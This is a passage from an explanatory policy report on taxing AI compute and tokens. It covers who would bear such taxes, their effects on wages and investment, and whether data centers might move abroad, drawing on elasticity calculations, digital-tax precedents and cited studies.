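The charge on companies that automate jobs away would be more precise, but the government would have to show why each job disappeared. McMorrow cited Acrisure, a Grand Rapids insurance company that planned to lay off more than 2,000 people because of its growing use of AI. If companies were taxed for such announcements, they would have good reason to blame the economy for layoffs instead. Bunn and Muresianu describe the same difficulty with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal program for workers who lose their jobs because of trade. Few eligible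 workers receive its benefits, partly because it is hard to show that trade caused a particular layoff.

McMorrow suspended her Senate campaign on July 5, according to ABC News' *Democrat Mallory McMorrow suspends her Michigan Senate campaign* (2026). Tom Steyer, a Democratic candidate for governor of California, had a similar idea. His campaign's *Tom Steyer Unveils “A Jobs Guarantee for the AI Era” Plan* includes a new tax on corporate AI use, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg Government that it would apply to large-scale corporate use and "not consumers". Candidates have a reason to prefer taxing corporate use, since voters would see a tax on their own subscriptions on every bill.

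### Taxing profits instead

A government can also avoid taxing business inputs by taxing AI companies' profits instead, ideally only the part that is economic rent. Korinek and Lockwood describe a cash-flow tax, which lets a company deduct the full cost of an investment immediately but not the interest on its loans.

As with the $100 machine in the previous section, the immediate deduction leaves the rate of return unchanged, so the tax gives the company no reason to cancel a project. At a 30% rate, the government in effect pays for 30% of a data center and collects 30% of what it earns. The government makes a net gain only when the project earns more than a normal return.

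This works only if the government shares losses as well as gains. An AI developer that built a $100 million data center and had no profits to deduct the cost from would need a $30 million check from the government, which would be hard to defend to voters. Korinek and Lockwood also warn that high profits can be a reward for risk. If nine AI companies fail and the tenth makes a large profit, that profit may be no more than what investors needed to expect before they would back all ten.

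Sen. Mark Kelly's roadmap for AI includes a looser version of this idea. *Kelly Releases AI for America*, published by his office, lists profits from AI advertising tools and "AI-based revenue windfalls" among the possible sources of money for his fund. Taxing the profits would be closer to a tax on economic rent, because a company can have a revenue windfall and still lose money.

Taxes on profits would also have to raise far more than they do now to make up for lost taxes on wages. Bloomberg Government cites budget office estimates for 2026 of $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes and $404 billion in corporate taxes. Replacing even half of the payroll taxes would require corporate tax revenue to more than triple. Jeremy Bearer-Friend, a professor at George Washington University, suggested that AI companies pay their tax in stock. Companies without profits could also pay this way, and the government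 would share in their later success, but it would have little to spend until it sold the shares or they paid dividends.

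## Who would end up paying

Lawmakers can choose who sends a compute tax to the government. Ramzanali names mainly operators, owners and cloud providers as the payers of taxes on data centers, and AI companies and their business customers as the payers of taxes on tokens or AI revenue. Price changes then shift part of the cost to others.

Suppose a provider sells tokens for $100 and the tax is $3. If the customer owes the tax, the provider might have to cut its price to $99 to keep enough business, so the customer pays $102 including the tax. If the provider owes the tax, it might raise its price to $102, send the government $3 and keep $99. In both cases, the customer loses $2 and the provider loses $1.

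Who legally owes the tax does matter while prices are fixed by contract. A customer with a one-year price guarantee would pay nothing extra that year if the provider owed the tax, but would pay immediately if the customer owed it. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites reporting that many of Anthropic's large customers have no long-term contracts, so the company could probably change what it charges them fairly soon.

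### The split in a competitive market

In a market where no seller can set the price, the split depends on how strongly each side responds to price:

buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

Demand elasticity is written as a positive number in the formula. If supply elasticity is 2 and demand elasticity is 1, buyers bear two thirds of the tax, as in the $3 example. The price to buyers rises by 2%, so they buy 2% less. Sellers receive 1% less and respond twice as strongly, so they also offer 2% less, and supply still matches demand. If the price had risen by only 1%, sellers would have offered 4% less while buyers wanted 1% less, and the shortage would have pushed the price up.

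The table gives the buyers' share for other combinations.

| Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity 0.5 | Demand elasticity 1 | Demand elasticity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 20% | 8% |
| 2 | 80% | 67% | 40% |
| 10 | 95% | 91% | 77% |

Between buyers and sellers, the side that can more easily do without the trade bears less of the tax. Sellers who can't reduce the amount they offer bear all of it.

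### Sellers that can set their own prices

The leading AI developers have some power over their prices, which the formula doesn't account for. Suppose a monopolist spends $4 to make each unit and loses one customer for every dollar it adds to the price. At $12, it sells eight units and makes a profit of $64. At $11 or $13 it would make $63, so $12 is the most profitable price.

With a tax of $2 per unit, the monopolist makes $48 if it keeps its price at $12 and $49 if it charges $13 and sells seven units, so it raises the price by $1, half the tax. Any monopolist passes on half of a per-unit tax if its cost per unit is constant and demand is linear, meaning that each extra dollar on the price loses the same number of sales.

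The monopolist passes on half of the tax but bears more than half of the loss. The government collects $14, the seven remaining customers pay $7 more in total, and the monopolist's profit falls by $15. The monopolist loses more than the government collects because it also loses a profitable sale.

A monopolist can also pass on more than the whole tax. If demand has a constant elasticity of 3, the most profitable price is always one and a half times the cost. A product that costs $4 to make sells for $6. A $1 tax raises the cost to $5 and the price to $7.50, so pass-through is 150%. The monopolist's profit still falls by 36%, because it sells about half as much.

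These examples use a fixed charge per unit, but Casar's bill would take a percentage of value or revenue. With a 3% tax on the price, the first monopolist would owe 36 cents a unit and raise its price by 6 cents, a pass-through of 17%. The second would pass on 100%. A seller gains less from raising its price under a percentage tax because the government takes a share of the increase. Sellers would therefore be more likely to pass on a fixed charge per token to customers than a percentage tax that raised the same money.

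### Scarce chips and later construction

When every chip in a data center is busy and customers are waiting, supply is nearly fixed. If the owner already charges as much as it can without leaving chips idle, a tax gives customers no reason to pay more, so the owner bears it. But if the owner has been charging less than that and limiting how much each customer can use, it can raise its price when the tax takes effect.

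AI companies may be able to absorb a small compute tax for a while. The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* finds that charging a constant price per token is consistent with putting adoption and growth ahead of immediate profit. A company with that strategy could accept lower profit to avoid discouraging new customers.

The supply of computing capacity can change a lot over a few years. Using Epoch AI's data on planned data centers, Peterson calculates that OpenAI's capacity could grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to about 9.6 by the end of 2028. An investor who has not started building can cancel if a tax makes the project unprofitable. With less new capacity, prices rise until building is profitable again, and users then pay most of the tax.

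Owners of existing chips can also escape the tax fairly quickly, without moving or selling the chips, by not replacing them as they lose value. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay on AI and inequality by Trammell and Patel, cites research estimating that GPUs lose 30% of their value each year. At that rate, chips worth $100 million today would be worth $49 million in two years.

Long contracts delay this adjustment for the companies that rent computing. Reuters reported that Anthropic had at least $518 billion of infrastructure obligations over about a decade, according to Peterson, and that it must pay around 80% of this even if it doesn't use the capacity. If a token tax reduced its sales, Anthropic would still owe that money, so it would probably do better to accept a lower price after tax than to leave chips idle. The cloud companies would bear less of the tax until these contracts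 ended.

Wyden's staff are therefore probably right that the companies building data centers would bear much of a new tax at first. This is less likely to hold after ten years, because by then those companies will have made most of their investment decisions with the tax in mind.

### How customers respond to AI prices

The best available evidence on demand comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy tokens from many companies. More than 20 companies may run the same open-weight model and charge different prices for it. The paper compares their daily sales of that model as their prices changed, so differences in model quality don't affect the result. A company whose price was 10% higher sold about 11% fewer tokens, an elasticity of 1.11.

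That figure measures how readily customers move between sellers of one model. Part of the measured response may not be customers' decisions, because OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper sellers. Customers could not avoid a tax on every seller by switching between them, and Demirer and colleagues say the demand elasticity for the whole market is substantially smaller. If that elasticity were 0.5 and the supply elasticity were 2, customers would bear 80% of the tax.

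The estimate probably captures only what customers do within days. Given more time, they can rewrite their software, try other models or drop projects. A seller that permanently faced an elasticity of 1.11 would maximize profit by charging about ten times its cost, which is hard to believe when 20 rivals offer the same model. Demirer and colleagues also expect a stronger long-run response, because token use has grown enormously as prices have fallen.

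Firms seem to switch models more slowly than they switch sellers. In Microsoft data from mid-2025, about half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others used a single model for more than 90% of their usage. Only the developer and its partners can run a closed model. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores, but they accounted for only a quarter of OpenRouter's token use by December 2025. A firm that has turned down a 90% saving is unlikely to change models to avoid a 3% tax.

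Customers can also switch to cheaper models from the same developer. Peterson cites data from the cloud platform Vercel, where OpenAI's token volume nearly doubled from June to July 2026 but the value of those tokens at published prices rose by only about 15%, which suggests a shift toward cheaper tokens. TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, which excerpts a June column by Peter Coy, reports that Altman called customers' complaints about the cost of AI "a huge issue". If customers switch to cheaper models when a tax raises prices, AI companies lose revenue even if they keep every customer.

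### Competition and profit margins

The market for running models has become less concentrated. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that the market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. The index is the sum of the squares of companies' percentage market shares, so a monopoly gives 10,000. The fall is roughly equivalent to going from two equal competitors to five.

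Competition can be weaker for particular uses of AI than in the market overall. Demirer and colleagues found that on OpenRouter in 2025, the concentration index was 3,000 to 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, and nearly 8,000 for translation. OpenRouter's customers don't represent the whole market, but a company that needs AI for programming may have fewer good choices than one would expect from the overall figure.

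Competition affects how much of a compute tax customers would end up paying. Companies that run open-weight models can all get the same models for free, and MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Observations About LLM Inference Pricing* argues that their prices should approach the cost of running them. On one service, Deep Infra, several models of similar size cost between 20 and 36 cents per million tokens. Sellers with so little profit to give up would have to pass on nearly all of a lasting tax. A developer of closed models may have more profit to give up, because customers pay much more for its tokens.

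Closed-model prices also change less often than open-model prices. Demirer and colleagues found a price change in 0.9% of weekly observations for closed models and 10.5% for open ones, weighted by use, and new closed models often started at their predecessors' prices. A closed-model developer that owed the tax might therefore absorb it until it released its next model. If the law required a separate charge on each invoice, customers would pay more from the first day.

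An economic model from the Toulouse School of Economics suggests that different customers would bear different shares of a compute tax. When a cheap open-weight rival appears, the customers who value AI least switch to it, and those who value it most stay with the premium model. The premium developer does best by cutting prices for the customers in between. A tax would presumably be hardest to pass on to this middle group and easiest to pass on to customers who need the developer's best model.

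AI developers' accounts give only a rough idea of how much of a compute tax they could absorb. Peterson reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. By September 2026 it reportedly expected a second consecutive quarter of positive adjusted operating income. In May its revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year, 3% of which is about $1.4 billion.

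A company that is losing money can still absorb a tax if investors keep covering its losses. According to Peterson, a private presentation projected that from 2026 to 2030 OpenAI would spend $278 billion more than it took in. Its investors are already funding growth, and they might accept a slightly larger deficit to keep prices down. They would be less willing if they expected the tax to be permanent.

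Revenue also overstates what a developer keeps. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces, which took about 16% of those sales in fees. If Anthropic owed 3% on a $100 sale, it would pay $3 out of the $84 left after the fee, or 3.6%. Anthropic might persuade the marketplace to share the tax, but cloud companies also supply much of its computing, so it isn't in a strong position to bargain.

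### Digital taxes that companies added to the bill

Amazon has responded to taxes on its revenue by charging sellers more. Since April 2020, Britain has charged the largest search engines, social networks and online marketplaces 2% of their revenue from British users. That September, Amazon raised the fees it charges independent sellers on its British site by 2%. On a £100 sale with a 15% commission, the fee rose from £15 to £15.30, and the extra 30 pence almost exactly covered the tax. A year earlier, Amazon had raised its fees in France by 3% in response to a 3% tax there.

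The British tax doesn't apply to Amazon's own sales of goods, so only the independent sellers competing with Amazon faced the higher fees. A token tax on sales could favor AI developers over small software companies in the same way.

Google added a charge to advertisers' bills of 2% for ads shown in Britain and 5% for ads shown in Austria, the same as the tax in each country. In France and Spain, where the tax is 3%, the charge was 2%. Apple left app prices unchanged in Britain, France and Italy and paid developers less.

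These decisions make it hard to believe that large AI companies would bear a tax just because Congress intended them to. But a charge on a bill can make customers appear to bear more of a tax than they do. Google sells many ads by auction, so an advertiser willing to pay £1 for a click can bid 98 pence, and the 2% charge brings the total to about £1. Google then bears the tax, even though it appears on the advertiser's bill. Most AI customers pay a posted price and cannot offset a charge this way, although large ones can negotiate.

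Chicago and Maryland tax the customer directly. Chicago applies its tax on leased property to computing that customers rent over the internet, and in January 2025 it raised the rate from 9% to 11%. In July 2025, Maryland began charging 3% on data and information technology services, including many that businesses buy from each other. It expected the tax to raise nearly $500 million a year.

Customers probably bear almost all of these local taxes. A cloud company can sell the same computing elsewhere, so it has no reason to lower its price for Chicago. In the formula, the supply elasticity for one city is very high. A national tax would leave the company fewer untaxed customers to sell to, so Chicago and Maryland probably overstate how much of a federal tax American customers would pay.

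Maryland also tried to prevent companies from passing on a tax. Its 2021 tax on digital advertising takes between 2.5% and 10% of revenue, and the law barred companies from adding it to bills as a separate charge. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that this ban violated the right to free speech. Even if the ban had survived, companies could have raised their ordinary prices. Casar, who wants AI providers to pay instead of consumers, would face the same difficulty.

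### Shareholders and consumers

A company's share of the tax falls on its owners through lower returns, its customers through higher prices or its workers through lower pay. Shareholders can lose as soon as Congress passes a tax, because share prices reflect profits that investors expect years from now. Someone who buys the shares afterward pays less for them and avoids much of the loss.

Peterson's calculations help show how much shareholders could lose. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI was valued at $852 billion and Anthropic at $965 billion. To justify these valuations in Peterson's main scenario, the two companies together would need revenue of $2.79 trillion in the tenth year and would keep 25% of it as cash. If they absorbed all of a 3% tax, they would keep about 22%, so shareholders would lose roughly 12% of the cash they expected that year. If the companies expected to keep 40% of revenue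 as cash instead, the loss would be 7.5%. Deducting the tax from taxable profits would make both losses somewhat smaller.

Wealthy people would pay most of the part that falls on shareholders. Trammell and Patel report that, of the public stock held by American households, the richest 1% own 54%, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%. If American households bore $100 of the tax in proportion to those holdings, the richest tenth would pay $93. Ownership of private companies is even more concentrated.

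If businesses passed the whole tax on to their customers, consumers would pay a little more for many purchases. Gordon and Patel warn that the cost of a token tax could spread across the economy this way. Under a 3% tax on business AI spending, the average adult would pay the $32 a year mentioned earlier, and people who spend more would pay more in dollars. If the government returned the money in equal payments, as Yang proposes, people who spent less than average would get back slightly more than they paid.

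### Whether workers pay through lower wages

Albrecht argues that a compute tax would fall on workers. He set out the reasoning in January, before the tax was widely discussed, in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026), a reply to the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argues that savers need a certain return, perhaps 3% to 5% a year after depreciation, to put off spending. If a tax takes part of that return, they save less and companies buy fewer machines. The remaining machines become more valuable, and investment stops falling only when savers again earn the return they need after tax. Workers then have less equipment, so they produce and earn less.

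Suppose the owners of machines receive 40% of national income and workers receive 60%. A tax that raises the cost of using every machine by 3% takes about 1.2% of national income. If savers insist on their old return, wages fall by 2% to cover it. If machines earned 70% of income, the same tax would take 2.1% of national income from workers who received only 30%, and wages would fall by 7%. This supports Albrecht's warning that taxing machines could harm workers more as automation spreads.

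Albrecht also says workers lose more when companies can easily replace them with machines, because a tax then makes companies cut back more on machines. In this example, though, the wage loss from a small tax depends on the share of national income that goes to machines. Easy replacement adds to that loss mainly if it has already raised that share.

In the example, the government also collects roughly what the workers lose. If it gave them the money, a small tax would leave them about where they started, apart from the lost production. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *Dos Capital*, where he rejects the claim that redistribution can't help and argues that payments can raise workers' living standards as well as reduce inequality. But if Albrecht's assumptions hold, the payments only replace lost wages, and the owners of machines lose nothing in the long run.

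His assumptions fit a permanent tax better than a new one. He allows that savers may require higher returns if machines become more expensive to produce as investment grows. A chip shortage has that effect, so for now the owners of chips and data centers would bear more of the tax than in his basic case. Compute is also only a small part of the country's equipment. If workers bore all of a 3% tax on business AI spending, it would cost the average member of the labor force about $49 a year.

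Trammell and Patel accept much of Albrecht's account of the economy today. They compare machines to hammers. More hammers make each worker more productive, but a third is of little use to someone with two hands. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that American companies could not easily replace workers with machines. If that remains true, investment raises wages and a tax that reduces investment lowers them.

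Trammell and Patel expect that adding robots will stop raising wages once machines can do every kind of work. Robots could then build and run other robots without human help, so adding more would no longer make workers scarcer. Trammell and Patel don't directly address what a tax would do to wages, but if adding robots no longer raises wages, a tax that reduced the number of robots wouldn't necessarily lower them.

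The link could break much sooner for some workers. If AI can do a clerk's job for $10 an hour, an employer has little reason to pay the clerk more than that. A 6% compute tax raises that limit to $10.60, so even today the tax might help workers who compete with AI. But it could lower the pay of workers who use AI as a tool to be more productive, like the nurse in the earlier example.

Albrecht thinks complete replacement is a remote and extreme case. It would require machines that could replace people in every task, or whose return stayed high no matter how many of them companies built. If AI equipment loses 30% of its value a year and savers want another 3%, the next machine must always earn at least 33% a year. Rapid progress makes this harder, because each new generation of chips reduces the value of the last.

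Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, which builds on Trammell and Patel's essay, notes that in the standard models of automation, labor's share of income falls toward zero once automation is advanced enough. That would not necessarily make workers poorer. Michel points out that wages can rise in a growing economy even if machine owners' income rises faster, and Trammell and Patel say wages could be very high after full automation.

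Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026) quotes the economist Tom Holden, who argues that if machines produce nearly everything, taxing them lowers the economy's growth rate. Today, he says, such taxes affect only the level of output. If growth fell from 10% a year to 9%, the economy would be 24% smaller after thirty years than it would be without the slowdown. This could hurt people who live on government payments as well as the owners of machines.

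Trammell and Patel agree that a tax on capital would damage growth more after full automation than it does now. They support a steep one anyway because they see almost no other way to limit inequality. Their argument concerns all capital in a fully automated economy, so it offers little support for a tax on compute alone in 2026. While most production still needs workers, Albrecht's account is the better guide to a permanent tax. However, the chip shortage and the low 3% rate both weaken his warning about wages.

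### Likely bearers by type of tax

The table's entries are inferences from the economics and from the digital taxes above, not measurements. The last column assumes what Korinek and Lockwood call transformative AI, meaning machines that can do virtually all economically valuable work.

If a tax applied only to consumers' use of AI, providers would probably pass it on to consumers quickly, even while chips were scarce, because they could use the same chips to serve untaxed businesses. Shareholders would bear a tax on true windfall profits because, as Gordon and Patel explain, the underlying investment would still be worthwhile.

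| Type of tax | First year or two, with chips scarce | After companies adjust what they build | If machines replace nearly all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual tax on installed chips | Owners of the chips | Mostly AI users, and some workers through lower pay | Owners of machines, and others through slower growth |
| Tax on new chips or data centers | Chip makers with high profits, and AI companies | Mostly AI users, and some workers through lower pay | Owners of machines, and others through slower growth |
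| Fixed charge per token | AI companies' shareholders, and customers where prices have room to rise | Mostly customers, who could pay more than the tax itself | Owners of machines and final consumers |
| Percentage tax on tokens or AI revenue | AI companies' shareholders, and customers if the tax is a separate charge | Mostly customers, with closed-model developers bearing part | Owners of machines and final consumers |
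| Token tax on consumers only | Mostly consumers | Mostly consumers | Consumers |
| Tax on windfall profits | Shareholders | Shareholders | Shareholders |

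## How much a tax would slow AI development or move it abroad

Critics who say a compute tax would hold back AI or drive it overseas seldom say by how much. The effect depends on the rate, whether the tax applies to building AI or using it, and how easily a company can do the taxed work in another country. The best evidence comes from AI prices, studies of other taxes, and forecasts of how slower tax write-offs and chip tariffs would affect data centers.

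### A small tax and a falling price

The earlier calculation of how long a tax would postpone automation can also show how long it would delay AI use in general. Suppose the price of a given capability halves every six months and sellers pass on the whole of a 3% tax. Buyers then reach each price about eight days later than they would have without the tax. The calculation is:

days of delay = 365 × ln(1 + tax rate) ÷ ln(yearly price ratio)

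The yearly price ratio is today's price divided by the price a year from now, which is 4 in this example.

According to Du, the median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under 50 cents in early 2026, which works out to halving about every six months. But the median covers models of very different ability, and measures that account for quality give widely different results.

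In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That price has fallen 13-fold a year, the fastest estimate, so a 3% tax would offset about four days of decline. The decline is fastest when a level of performance is new and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years, when the tax would offset a week. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that prices fell five- to tenfold a year between April 2024 and November 2025, so the tax would offset five to seven days of decline.

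Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found a much slower decline by looking at all the models on sale instead of only the cheapest. From January 2025 to July 2026, the list price of a token from a model of constant ability fell about 40% a year (95% confidence interval: 10% to 59%). Half of the decline came in two months of 2025, when cheap new models entered the data, and this price did not fall from January to July 2026. The list prices of individual models fell only about 7% a year.

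| How fast the price falls | Delay from a 3% tax | From a 10% tax | From a 30% tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year (cheapest way to reach a test score) | 4 days | 14 days | 37 days |
| Half every six months (assumed) | 8 days | 25 days | 69 days |
| 40% a year (average model of constant ability) | 21 days | 68 days | 6 months |
| 7% a year (one model's own price) | 5 months | 16 months | Almost 4 years |

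The row that applies to a business depends on how readily it changes models. As the previous section explained, most firms do nearly all their work with one model, so few get the full 13-fold decline. But they upgrade from time to time, and Ramp's customers have lowered their costs partly by choosing cheaper models. For a typical business, three weeks seems a fairer estimate than eight days. A three-week delay is still short, but a 30% tax would delay the same business by six months.

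These calculations assume that the tax would not slow the decline in prices, which critics dispute. If the tax slowed the decline from 40% a year to 37%, prices after five years would be about 28% higher than without it. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the largest part of the decline, about threefold a year, to better algorithms. Developers find better algorithms through experiments that need computing power, so a tax on training would threaten this progress more directly than a tax on tokens.

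### Why frontier training is different

Falling prices help a company that does the same amount of computing each year, but the developers of the most advanced models increase their computing so quickly that their total spending still rises. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI's spending has grown threefold a year. A 3% tax on all of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending would have been $13 million in 2023 and would now be close to $1.2 billion a year.

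If a developer's budget quadruples every year, it grows enough in about eight days to cover a 3% tax. That growth depends on investors continuing to supply the money, which they seem willing to do for now. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) concludes from Anthropic's construction plans that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on how fast frontier developers add computing power. If the limit is instead the supply of chips or electricity, a small tax costs developers and chip owners money without reducing the amount of computing they can get.

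Customers who always want the best model don't benefit much from falling prices either. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a set of tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models were larger and used more tokens reasoning through each problem. A 3% tax would add to a bill that is already growing, and these customers can't offset it by waiting a few days for a lower price.

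### What other taxes have done to patents and investment

Irwin and colleagues, who favor token taxes, accept that higher personal and corporate taxes reduce patenting and influence where innovative companies locate. The most detailed American evidence comes from *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues, 2022), which tracks inventors' patents from 1920 onward. States that raised taxes ended up with fewer patents and inventors, though the average quality of the patents did not fall. Inventors who worked for companies were especially sensitive to corporate taxes.

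This supports the critics on the direction of the effect, but its size is harder to apply to a compute tax. Some of the inventors moved to another state, which is much easier than moving an AI company to Brazil. The taxes were also on income, while a compute tax is on an input or on sales. Still, a 3% tax on sales can take a large share of profit. In the previous section's example, it took 12%, which is equivalent to raising the tax rate on profit by 12 points.

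Irwin and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva as evidence that innovative firms move to countries with lower taxes. That study examined individual inventors rather than firms. It found that top income tax rates substantially affected where the most successful foreign inventors lived, but had very little effect on inventors in their home country. Many AI researchers in the United States come from abroad, so the finding is relevant to income taxes, but a compute tax wouldn't change their salaries unless employers cut pay to cover it.

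Studies of depreciation rules offer closer evidence on a data center tax, because they measure how companies respond when equipment becomes cheaper. *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) uses data on more than 120,000 firms to study two periods when Congress let companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner. Relative to other investment, investment in eligible equipment rose by 10.4% in the first period and 16.9% in the second. Small firms responded almost twice as strongly as large ones. Firms responded strongly when the deduction saved them cash immediately, but not when the savings came later.

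The largest data center builders are therefore probably less sensitive to such rules than the average firm in the study. AI developers without taxable profits get no immediate cash from a deduction, so they would lose little at first if Congress repealed it. A tax on their revenue would take cash immediately, and might reduce investment more than a depreciation change that cost them the same amount over time.

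The Congressional Research Service's estimate, described earlier, implies a smaller response. If companies responded to a tax in the same proportion, raising the cost of using data centers by 3% would lower investment in them by about 1.8%.

Costinot and Werning estimate that the best tax on robots is 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value, as noted earlier. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles favor a temporary tax in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022). In their model, today's routine workers chose their occupations before automation became cheap and cannot switch. They conclude that the government should tax robots only until those workers retire, because younger people can train for other jobs.

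The argument for a temporary tax applies to AI only if younger people can tell which jobs are safe. A student who avoids clerical work and becomes a programmer may find that AI does that job too, so the reason for the tax could last longer than one generation. Neither study estimates how much a tax would slow invention. Their low rates are consistent with a 3% tax on AI, but they don't show that AI development would continue at its current pace.

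### Slower write-offs for data centers

Proposals from Senators Warner and Wyden would end the immediate deduction for data center equipment, which would raise the cost of data centers without taxing compute directly. In the earlier example, spreading the deduction for $100,000 of chips over five years cost a company about $2,900, about as much as a 3% tax on buying them would. Estimates of the proposals' effects are therefore a fair guide to the effects of a low tax on hardware.

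Warner's bill, introduced in July, would apply to data centers used at least 20% for AI. It would exempt buildings with one of the two highest ratings for environmental design. Wyden's plan would deny the deduction to new data centers and add his tax on gross receipts. In *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment*, Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and make the economy less than 0.05% smaller in the long run. Once they allow for the smaller economy, the revenue falls to about $18 billion.

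Most of that money is tax that companies would owe anyway, paid earlier. Revenue starts at $6.9 billion in 2027 and turns slightly negative by 2034, when companies are still claiming deductions they would otherwise have used up. A permanent 3% tax on chips would keep raising money, so it would probably reduce investment for longer than the change in timing does.

The Tax Foundation opposes both proposals and wants businesses to deduct investment immediately, so its finding of a small effect is more persuasive than a supporter's would be. But the estimate depends on how much investment the bill covers. Lautz and colleagues assume $65 billion in 2027, after guessing that half of data centers would pass the 20% threshold and a tenth would earn the environmental exemption. They also cite a Goldman Sachs forecast that a few large technology companies will invest $581 billion in 2026. Not all of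 that is for data centers, but if the bill covered much more of it than they assume, the revenue and the harm would be greater. Even in their highest scenario, with $101 billion of affected investment, the loss is below 0.05%.

Lautz and colleagues are more worried about relocation, because the proposals cover only data centers in the United States, but they don't estimate how many would move. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute has a similar worry about blocking data centers. But according to Leddy, he expects companies to build them without subsidies because of the demand for AI and other online services. If he is right, losing a tax break worth about 3% of the price of chips would drive few data centers abroad.

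### What chip tariffs would do

The largest estimates of harm come from the debate over tariffs. In January 2026 the Trump administration put a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips but exempted those for American data centers. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, estimates in *Applying Semiconductor Tariffs to Data Centers Would Cost the U.S. $90 Billion* (2026) that ending the exemption and extending the tariff to servers would raise data center construction costs by 15.6%. CCIA assumes that computing equipment makes up 78% of spending on data centers and that the country imports 80% of it, then multiplies those shares by 25%.

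CCIA predicts that companies would cancel, delay or relocate about 20% of the data centers planned for 2026 to 2030, or $450 billion of construction ($90 billion a year). The Next Web's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* points out that CCIA's members include companies that would pay the tariff, and calls the 80% import share the most important assumption. But the increase in costs varies only from 13.7% to 17.6% across the World Trade Organization range that CCIA relies on, which is 70% to 90%. The prediction depends at least as much on how strongly builders respond to that increase.

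CCIA's figures imply that a 1% increase in cost affects about 1.3% of construction. That is close to the elasticity in ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), which comes from a study of information technology goods in general. Data center builders may respond less to cost than someone deciding whether to replace a laptop if they have customers waiting for computing power, or more if they are choosing between Texas and Mexico.

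The $90 billion figure also overstates the loss to the economy. CCIA treats all the missing construction as lost gross domestic product (GDP), but GDP leaves out imports. Under CCIA's own assumptions, imported equipment accounts for about 62% of a data center's cost, so $90 billion less construction would mean $56 billion less in imports and a direct GDP loss closer to $34 billion. Some of the projects would only be delayed, and CCIA does not say how many.

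By CCIA's reasoning, a 3% tax on all computing equipment would add about 2.3% to the cost of a data center and affect about 3% of planned construction. That is higher than the 1.8% implied by the Congressional Research Service's estimate, but of the same order of magnitude.

Other tariff estimates are for much larger taxes. ITIF, which wants the government to remove its chip tariffs, calculates that a 25% tariff on all semiconductors would lower GDP by $170 per person in the first year. The tariff would also raise the price of phones and many other products besides AI. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimates in *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* that the burden of a 100% tariff on chips and everything containing them would be $1.4 trillion, though it does not expect the administration to go that far. These estimates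 are a warning about high rates on hardware, but they are of little use for predicting the effects of a 3% tax on tokens.

### What could move abroad

Restrepo and Senator Rounds warned that a tax could push AI development overseas, and Rounds told Roll Call that he did not want decisions about AI made in China. ITIF calls Brazil and Mexico the newest hotspots for data center investment and notes that the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to become a hub. It says AI companies are already looking abroad because of opposition to data centers at home, so some construction could move abroad even without a tax.

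Training is the easiest part of AI development to move. A developer can train a model in Mexico and send it over the internet to the United States, where customers use it as before. If a $100 million training run would incur a 3% tax at home, training abroad saves $3 million, minus any extra cost of building and operating there.

Existing data centers cannot move, and a new one needs chips that are scarce everywhere. According to CCIA, Taiwan makes all American-brand AI servers and has 92% of the world's capacity for the most advanced processors. A company building in Brazil therefore has to wait for equipment from the same suppliers as one building in Ohio. Export controls can also make moving abroad harder. In 2023 the United States began requiring licenses to ship its most advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates, which let the U.S. government influence how much AI development could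 move there. That requirement did not cover Brazil or Mexico.

Delay is expensive because AI chips lose value quickly. At the 30% a year that Trammell and Patel cite, $1 billion of chips loses about $29 million in the first month. A company that built abroad to avoid a one-time 3% tax would lose as much as it saved if its chips sat idle for just over a month. A yearly tax of 3% of the chips' current value would total about 10% of their original price over their lifetime, so avoiding it would be worth a delay of up to three and a half months. Avoiding a one-time 30% tax would be worth a delay of up to a year.

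These delays matter less to a company that has not yet chosen a site, since it needs land, permits and a power connection in any country. It might choose whichever site can supply electricity first. The tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour in Salinas's bill would cost a one-gigawatt data center running continuously for a year about $88 million. But electricity prices often differ between regions by more than that rate, so a company could gain more from cheap, available power than from avoiding the tax.

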